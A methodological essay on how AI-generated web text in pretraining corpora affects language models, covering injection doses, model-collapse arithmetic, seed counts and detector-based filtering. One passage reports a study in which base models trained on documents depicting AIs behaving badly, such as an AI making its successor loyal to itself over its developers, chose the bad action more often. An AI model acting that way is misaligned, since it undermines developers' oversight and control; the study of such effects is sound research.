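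The test measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For example, English allows "Only the people Anna knows have ever complained" but not "The people only Anna knows have ever complained". The table gives the percentage correct for four of the constructions. Guessing would score 50.

| Construction | No generated text | 1% unrelated generated text | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
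|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with words such as "each" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "It's himself that..." | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" after a nearby noun | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

At the 1 percent dose, accuracy improved on eight of the nine constructions. The smallest dose contained only about 30 examples of a construction, each repeated 20 times during training, but it raised accuracy on "It's himself that..." from 37.2 to 72.3 percent. A contamination study with a lowest dose of 1 percent would have missed most of that change.

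The arm with unrelated generated text is a useful control for content because it tests whether any generated text would have had the same effect. Testing whether human-written examples would have worked equally well requires an arm with human text.

This control also indicates how uncertain the results are. Adding unrelated generated text changed accuracy by 5 points on average across the nine constructions, and by almost 11 points for "there" with words such as "each". Either unrelated generated text affects grammar or two training runs can differ that much by chance. Telling which would require several seeds for each corpus, but the paper's tables give only one figure for each. The largest gains are too big for this uncertainty to matter, but the drop from 41.9 to 31.0 percent for "only" with "ever" as the dose increased could easily be chance.

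### Behaviour closer to a chatbot's

None of the injection studies described here measured calibration, the diversity of a model's outputs, which company a model names as its maker, or how much it sounds like a chatbot. Tice and colleagues came closest by testing how base models expect an AI assistant to behave in 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

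For each of 2,671 scenarios, the team generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves either well or badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The team trained one model with the good examples and another with the bad ones, which made up about 1 percent of the training data in each case. It held back the other scenarios to test whether any effect carried over to them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each base model chose the bad action.

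| Added documents | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios without matching documents. The effect of the bad examples is much less certain. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so a rise from 45 to 51 percent might only mean that the model's choices became more random. The team trained one model for each condition because of the cost, and its standard errors describe variation between eight prompt formats, not between training runs.

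The same group of language models wrote both sets of documents, on the same subject and in the same formats, so the gap between 51 and 9 percent must come mainly from what the AIs in the documents do. Human journalism and fiction about AI might have a similar effect. This supports the earlier concern that new subject matter can change a base model's behaviour even without contamination. An arm with human-written stories about well-behaved AIs would test it directly.

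Tice and colleagues have published their models and documents, so other researchers could run random-number, calibration and self-identification tests on them without training new models. This would show whether adding 1 percent generated text about AI also changes how a base model answers unrelated questions. The team added multiple-choice questions to the last stage of training for every model, so calibration tests should include questions in other formats.

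### Replacing human text over several generations

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) used a simple mathematical case to show that the damage from model collapse depends strongly on whether the original human text stays in the corpus.

They considered a series of linear regressions. The first model is fitted to real data with d input variables, T data points and random noise of variance σ². Each model then generates T new data points, with fresh noise, for the next. If the new data replace the old, the expected test error of model n is

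error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the new data join all the old data, it is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

With replacement, the noise from each generation is added in full to the earlier errors, but with accumulation, the new data in generation i make up only 1/i of the corpus. Their noise is therefore divided by i, and its contribution to the squared error by i². The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

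A third possibility is to discard all the old data but generate a larger set each time, so that the corpus is as big as it would be with accumulation. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is slow but has no upper limit. Relative to the first model, the errors are:

| Model | Replace | Replace with a larger generated set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
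| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, and then on stories the models had written. Test loss rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept. Loss also rose under replacement when the generated set was made as large as the accumulated corpus, so accumulation didn't help only by providing more text. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, made the loss rise faster under replacement. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of losing human writing.

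Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about training on model output in their work on model collapse, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the preprint's experiments as keeping the number of samples constant and drawing them all from the previous model, which is replacement. The web is closer to accumulation because many old pages stay online, so a fivefold error after five generations is a poor forecast for models trained on the web.

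An injection experiment should report how much human text each corpus contains as well as the generated share. A corpus with 10 billion human and 10 billion generated tokens is 50 percent generated, and so is one with 1 billion of each, but the first gives the model ten times as much human writing. Generated text can still do harm when the error has a limit. In the table, the fifth model's error is 46 percent above the first's even with accumulation, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

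### Seeds and cost

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with 1 billion parameters and a corpus of 20 billion tokens, that is

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Five doses with three seeds each require 15 runs, or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. A control arm for each of the four nonzero doses adds 12 runs and brings the total to about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations.

Other teams' reports help convert this into GPU time. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs to train one model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A run in the example would take about 105 hours on one GPU at that rate, and about 130 at the rate of Hugging Face's experiment with 96 snapshots. The 15 runs would need between 1,600 and 1,900 GPU hours, and all 27 would need between 2,800 and 3,500, which is less than a fifth of what Tice and colleagues used for one model.

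Three seeds are a minimum. If s is the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus and r is the number of seeds in each arm, the difference between two arms has a 95 percent margin of error of

t · s · √(2/r)

where t is 2.78 for three seeds and 2.31 for five. The margin is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations with three seeds and 1.5 with five.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) gives an example of how large s can be. Across three seeds, its baseline models with 160 million parameters had an average perplexity of 405 on a word-prediction test, with a standard deviation of 46. Its models with 1 billion parameters had an average of 114 and a standard deviation of 6.4. With three seeds per arm, a researcher could detect a change of about 26 percent in the small models and 13 percent in the larger ones. The spread will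 be different for other tests, so the researcher should first measure it by training several models on the clean corpus. If it is too large, it is usually better to drop a dose and train more seeds.

### From small models to large ones

Few groups can afford 27 runs with models as large as those in use, so they need results from smaller models to carry over. Some results do. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated their comparison of generators by training models of 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. The smallest generator gave the worst data at every trained model size, and generators with more than a billion parameters brought little or no consistent gain.

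The best amount of generated text to add is less consistent across studies. Kang and colleagues found that a high share of generated text hurt larger models more, and that the best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50 percent to 30 percent as models and corpora grew. *Continually self-improving AI* found no such decline. In runs at the trillion-token scale, it used 125 billion generated tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model and 250 billion for a 6-billion-parameter model. The two studies generated their text in different ways, so neither trend is a safe rule for web contamination.

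It is especially hard to extend a finding of no effect from small models to larger ones. In the study that added noise rather than chatbot text, 10 percent noise left the perplexity of the 160-million-parameter models unchanged at 405 but raised that of the billion-parameter models from 114 to 142. In the experiments described earlier, larger models also learned more from rare tasks and from leaked test questions. A larger model might therefore pick up chatbot phrases from a dose of 0.01 percent even if a small one doesn't.

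Repetition is also a problem. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes the failure of small data-mixture experiments to predict large ones to it. A set of 200 million generated tokens is 1 percent of a 20-billion-token corpus. Keeping the share at 1 percent in a run of 2 trillion tokens requires either 20 billion generated tokens or a hundred repetitions of the same set, and a model trained on the same refusal a hundred times may memorise it. Researchers should therefore keep the number of repetitions constant when they increase the size of the experiment.

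Running the experiment at several model sizes also helps. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so repeating the 15 runs at both 150 million and 400 million parameters would add only about 18 percent to the total. If the effect grows steadily with size, the researcher can at least say that it probably doesn't disappear in larger models.

### Curated text and web contamination

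Most of these experiments used text generated to teach a model something. For example, Kang and colleagues asked for clear, well-structured English, and Renduchintala and Bhatia asked for particular constructions. People who publish chatbot text on the web have other aims, such as selling a product or attracting search traffic. They use many chatbots, often edit the result, and may publish nearly the same page on hundreds of sites.

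Curated text may therefore make contamination look harmless, because tidy explanations lower the loss in a way that many similar advertisements would not. It may also exaggerate the effect on behaviour. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario in each direction, a far more focused set than a crawler is likely to collect by accident.

To imitate the mix of pages on the web more closely, the researcher could sample pages from old snapshots, describe each one in a sentence, and ask several chatbots to write a page of the same type and length. The generated pages should then pass through the same quality filter and deduplication as the human ones. The researcher should measure the amount of generated text after these steps, since the filter may remove a larger share of one kind of page than the other.

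Researchers can also inject generated pages that a detector has found in recent snapshots. These pages have a realistic mixture of chatbots, editing and purposes, but they bring in topics from after 2021, so the control arm needs recent human-written pages on the same topics. The detector's mistakes reduce the difference between the arms. If 10 percent of the pages in the generated arm are human-written and 10 percent of those in the control arm are generated, the arms differ by only 80 percent of the intended dose.

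## Filtering generated text out and retraining

A filtering experiment directly tests the effect of the generated pages in a real corpus, which most injection experiments only imitate. The researcher trains one set of models on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the pages that a detector flags. Earlier experiments used a similar method to remove a topic. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without text related to biological threats. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, which made up 9.3 percent of their pretraining data, and replaced it with repeated documents from the remaining data.

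### Four corpora

Besides changing the share of generated text, removing flagged pages makes the corpus smaller. Because nearly all the generated pages are recent, it also makes the remaining text older on average and changes the mix of topics. The researcher therefore needs a control corpus with the same amount of text removed at random from the same dates and topics.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages. Half are from before 2022 and were all written by people, and 48 percent of the other half are AI-generated. The overall generated share is then 24 percent, which matches the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for the web in August 2026. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 15 of the older pages and 200 of the recent ones.

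| Corpus | Pages | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 24% |
| Flagged pages removed | 785 | 6.1% |
| 15 older and 200 recent pages removed at random | 785 | 18.4% |
| Flagged pages removed, then put back | 1,000 | 24% |

Comparing the full corpus with the filtered one measures the combined effect of everything the filter changed. Comparing the full corpus with the one that had pages removed at random mostly shows the effect of having less text, and less recent text. The most important comparison is between the two reduced corpora, which have the same size and mix of dates but differ in whether the removed pages were the flagged ones.

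The fourth corpus contains the same pages as the first, so its models should behave the same apart from variation between runs. If they don't, the filtering program has changed something else, such as the order of the documents. A researcher can learn more by putting back only some of the flagged pages. For example, people wrote nearly all the flagged pages from before 2022, so putting those back shows how removing them affected the model.

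Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, used a random control of this kind. They suspected that base models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt because their training data contains passages in which two phrases follow the same pattern. To test this, they continued training GPT-2 models on text in which they had replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random one. The models' accuracy on tasks taught by example fell by 51 percent, compared with 2 percent when the team replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Without this control, the larger drop could have been a general effect of damaged text.

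Matching the control corpus to the filtered one by randomly removing recent pages also removes some generated text. As the table shows, this lowers the control's share of generated text from 24 percent to 18.4 percent, so the two corpora differ by only 12 percentage points. If the researcher has spare text, it is better to replace each flagged page with an unflagged page of the same date and topic. In the example, this gives a filtered corpus of 1,000 pages with 8 percent generated text. The full corpus then serves as the control, and the difference is 16 points.

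### What a filter leaves behind

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the human share of a corpus after an imperfect classifier has filtered it. The equivalent formula for the generated share, with θ as the share before filtering, is

remaining share = (1 − sensitivity) × θ / [(1 − sensitivity) × θ + specificity × (1 − θ)]

In the example, the numerator is 0.20 × 0.24, or 0.048, and the human part of the denominator is 0.97 × 0.76, or 0.737. Generated text therefore makes up 0.048 / 0.785, or 6.1 percent, of the filtered corpus. The filter also discards 3 percent of the human text, and this discarded human text is about a tenth of everything the filter removes.

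A freely available detector would do worse on many pages. Visokay and colleagues put Open Pangram's sensitivity at 0.725 for fully generated English text. If that figure and the false-positive rates from old web pages hold for a corpus like the August 2026 snapshot, the results are:

| Pages | Generated share before | Generated share after | Human text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
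| English and another language | 20.2% | 8.9% | 28.5% |

The detector's sensitivity is only 0.363 on non-English text, so filtering would lower the generated share of those pages from 17 percent to about 12. A researcher with a limited budget should probably run the experiment on English pages, where the detector works best and false positives do the least harm.

### The human text that gets lost

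Detectors wrongly discard some kinds of human text more than others. Those that treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing tend to flag formal and formulaic prose, and may flag text by second-language writers who use a smaller vocabulary. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tested a score based partly on how varied a text's vocabulary is. With its threshold set to flag 5 percent of human text, the score flagged 21.1 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. Setting each threshold on a separate sample of 100 documents of the same kind brought all three rates down to 4.4 percent. The test was very small and used documents made from templates, so the exact rates mean little, but calibrating a detector separately for each genre is sensible and takes little work.

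A detector with a low overall error rate can still remove much of one genre. Suppose 10 percent of human pages are formal, and a detector wrongly flags 21 percent of these and 1 percent of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is 3 percent, as in the main example. After filtering, formal pages make up 8.1 percent of the human text instead of 10. A model trained on the filtered text might sound less formal, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of removing chatbot text.

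Calibration can change for a similar reason. Suppose people complete a legal clause with the standard wording in 90 percent of cases, and the detector discards 20 percent of the pages with this wording but only 1 percent of the rest. The standard wording then appears in 88 percent of the remaining cases. A model that predicts the filtered corpus perfectly will be slightly underconfident about how people write.

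A placebo filter controls for the detector's tendency to flag formal human writing, which random removal doesn't do because it takes formal and informal pages alike. The researcher runs the same detector with the same threshold on a corpus from before 2022, where nearly all the flagged pages are human-written, and trains models with and without those pages. Any difference beyond that of random removal comes from losing this kind of human writing. If filtering changes models trained on the old corpus as much as those trained on the new one, there is no evidence that the generated text mattered.

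A filter can also change how many test questions a corpus contains. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some quality filters raise the proportion of leaked benchmark items in training data. The researcher should therefore search every corpus in the experiment for the test items before comparing scores.

### Filtering by date, source or phrase

Some filters remove generated text without a detector. The table compares four filters for a corpus that starts with 24 percent generated text, on the assumption that stock chatbot phrases appear in 2 percent of generated pages.

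| What the filter keeps | Generated share left | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pages a detector doesn't flag | 6.1% | Some formal and formulaic writing |
| Pages captured before 2022 | Near zero | Everything people wrote later |
| Pages on .edu and .gov sites | About 6% | Shops, blogs, forums and most news |
| Pages without stock chatbot phrases | 23.6% | Articles and jokes about chatbots |

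Filtering by date is the most thorough, but it turns the experiment into a comparison of old and new text, which also differ in topic and style. Filtering by source is about as thorough as the detector in the example and doesn't require one. But a model trained only on university and government pages learns to write like those institutions, so the control would need human-written pages in the same style. Choosing sources is more useful within a genre, for example to compare news sites that publish a lot of generated text with similar sites that publish little.

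Phrase filters miss most generated pages, so they are nearly useless for a test of ordinary prose. They are more useful for studying refusals or self-introductions, because the pages most likely to teach a model those behaviors contain the phrases. For these studies, the researcher should use a phrase filter together with a detector, then read a sample of the removed pages and restore any journalism.

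The two kinds of filter can overlap more than they seem to. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) deals with leftover chatbot phrases, like the one its title imitates, in the datasets used to build and test detectors. A detector trained on examples that still contain these phrases can learn to rely on them, and may then miss pages whose publishers deleted them. To check for this, a researcher can delete the phrases from some known chatbot text and see whether the detector still flags it.

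### Experiments that have tried it

The closest published experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia passages. The fine-tuned model wrote new second halves for the passages, and they then fine-tuned the original model on a mixture of the human and generated versions. They repeated this for nine generations. Their detector was trained on the output of 27 language models. On unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, it ranked a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one 94 percent of the time.

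The team drew a new training set from the mixture rather than deleting the flagged passages. Passages the detector rated as human were more likely to be drawn, and could appear up to ten times. Compared with training on the whole mixture, this lowered the final model's perplexity by between 1.5 and 25.7 percent in all 12 combinations of model, sampling method and mixture. MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of a model's text with that of human text and so comes close to measuring distributional fidelity, improved in nine combinations and got worse in three.

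When half of the passages were human, the method did better than a perfect filter that kept only those. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen generated text has value, but the improvement could also come from more training. By the paper's description, the new training set was 1.5 times the size of the mixture, while a perfect filter would leave only half of the mixture. The models could therefore have trained on three times as many passages, counting repeats. Training on a set of the same size drawn without the detector would show how much the extra training matters, and would also help to interpret the improvement over the whole mixture.

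*Regurgitative Training* (2024) shows how much the benefit of selecting human-looking text can depend on the detector. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,000 machine translations from German to English, starting with those that a detector scored as most human. This order worked better than a random one for translations by Llama 2 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5. It didn't help with translations by GPT-4, which the detector was worst at recognising. GPT-4's translations were barely better than GPT-3.5's on a standard measure of quality, so a weak detector is a more likely explanation than a lack of room for improvement. Testing only GPT-4's translations might have suggested that it makes no difference how human the training text looks.

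None of these experiments pretrained language models on a web corpus with and without its generated pages. Commercial developers may have done so privately, but they have published little about it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a web corpus that includes Common Crawl text up to October 2025. It lists filters for quality, repetition, personal information, sensitive content, and advertising or navigation lines, but none aimed at generated text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing older web collections with more recent ones and generating additional synthetic data. Because filters are often described only briefly, these reports are weak evidence about what developers remove.

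Ordinary quality filters catch some machine-made text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which leads crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0 percent of the captured maze pages, and a search of two FineWeb snapshots found one of 36 captured pages. But the filters for a code corpus kept 93.6 percent of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain, although about two thirds of the audited samples had defects. Chatbot pages are fluent and mostly make sense, so we should expect quality filters to treat them more like the code than the maze pages.

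### When filtering changes nothing

Suppose the filtered models behave just like the others. The first thing to work out is how much of the contamination the experiment removed. If the effect of generated text is proportional to its share, a filter that lowers the share from 24 to 6.1 percent tests

(24 − 6.1) / 24 = 0.75

or about three quarters of the effect. With the randomly reduced corpus as the control, the fraction is (18.4 − 6.1) / 24, or about half.

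The researcher should divide both the measured difference and its margin of error by this fraction. If the models differ by 0.00, with a margin of 0.03, the full effect could be as large as 0.04 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The second result is useful if the researcher expected an effect of 0.10, because it rules that out, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 0.05.

The pages that a detector misses are probably not typical, and may be the ones that people edited most or that newer chatbots wrote. Filtering removes more of the effect than calculated if the missed pages contain fewer of the habits being studied, and less if the detector mostly catches crude spam. To learn what kinds of pages are missed, the researcher can mix some labelled chatbot pages into the corpus before filtering and look at which ones get through. The missed pages in a real corpus can't be sampled and tested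 directly because nobody knows which they are.

The test also has to be able to detect an effect. Myakala and colleagues tested whether removing generated text would restore a model's ability to learn facts. They hid eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70 percent generated, removed increasing amounts of the collection, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model recalled all or nearly all of the facts before any filtering, so there was nothing to restore. Its recall stayed the same until they had removed more than 60 percent of the collection, and fell at 75 percent because by then the filter was deleting the facts. They say the result can't show whether filtering helps. A pretraining experiment can avoid this problem by including one injection arm with a large dose of chatbot text. If even that dose doesn't change the score, the score is a poor test of contamination.

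The assumption that the effect is proportional to the share of generated text may also be wrong. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If this held for web text, a corpus with 6.1 percent generated text would be about as harmful as one with 24 percent, and filtering would appear useless. This is unlikely to be a general rule, because moderate amounts of rewritten text lowered the loss in some experiments.

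For prompts in chat format, though, there is good reason to expect a similar problem. In the invented random-number example, people answer 7 in 30 percent of cases and chatbots in 90 percent. If we treat shares of pages as shares of text, a perfect predictor gives these results:

| Prompt | No generated text | Filtered, 6.1% | Full, 24% | Part of the effect tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 30% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 75% |
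| Chat format, 400 times as common in generated text | 30% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 3% |

In chat format, the filter removes 80 percent of the generated text but changes the prediction by less than two percentage points. To bring the generated share for that context down to 10 percent, the detector would have to catch about 99.9 percent of generated text. No detector described here comes near that on web pages, so a researcher studying chat-format prompts will learn more by adding small doses of generated text to a corpus from before 2022.
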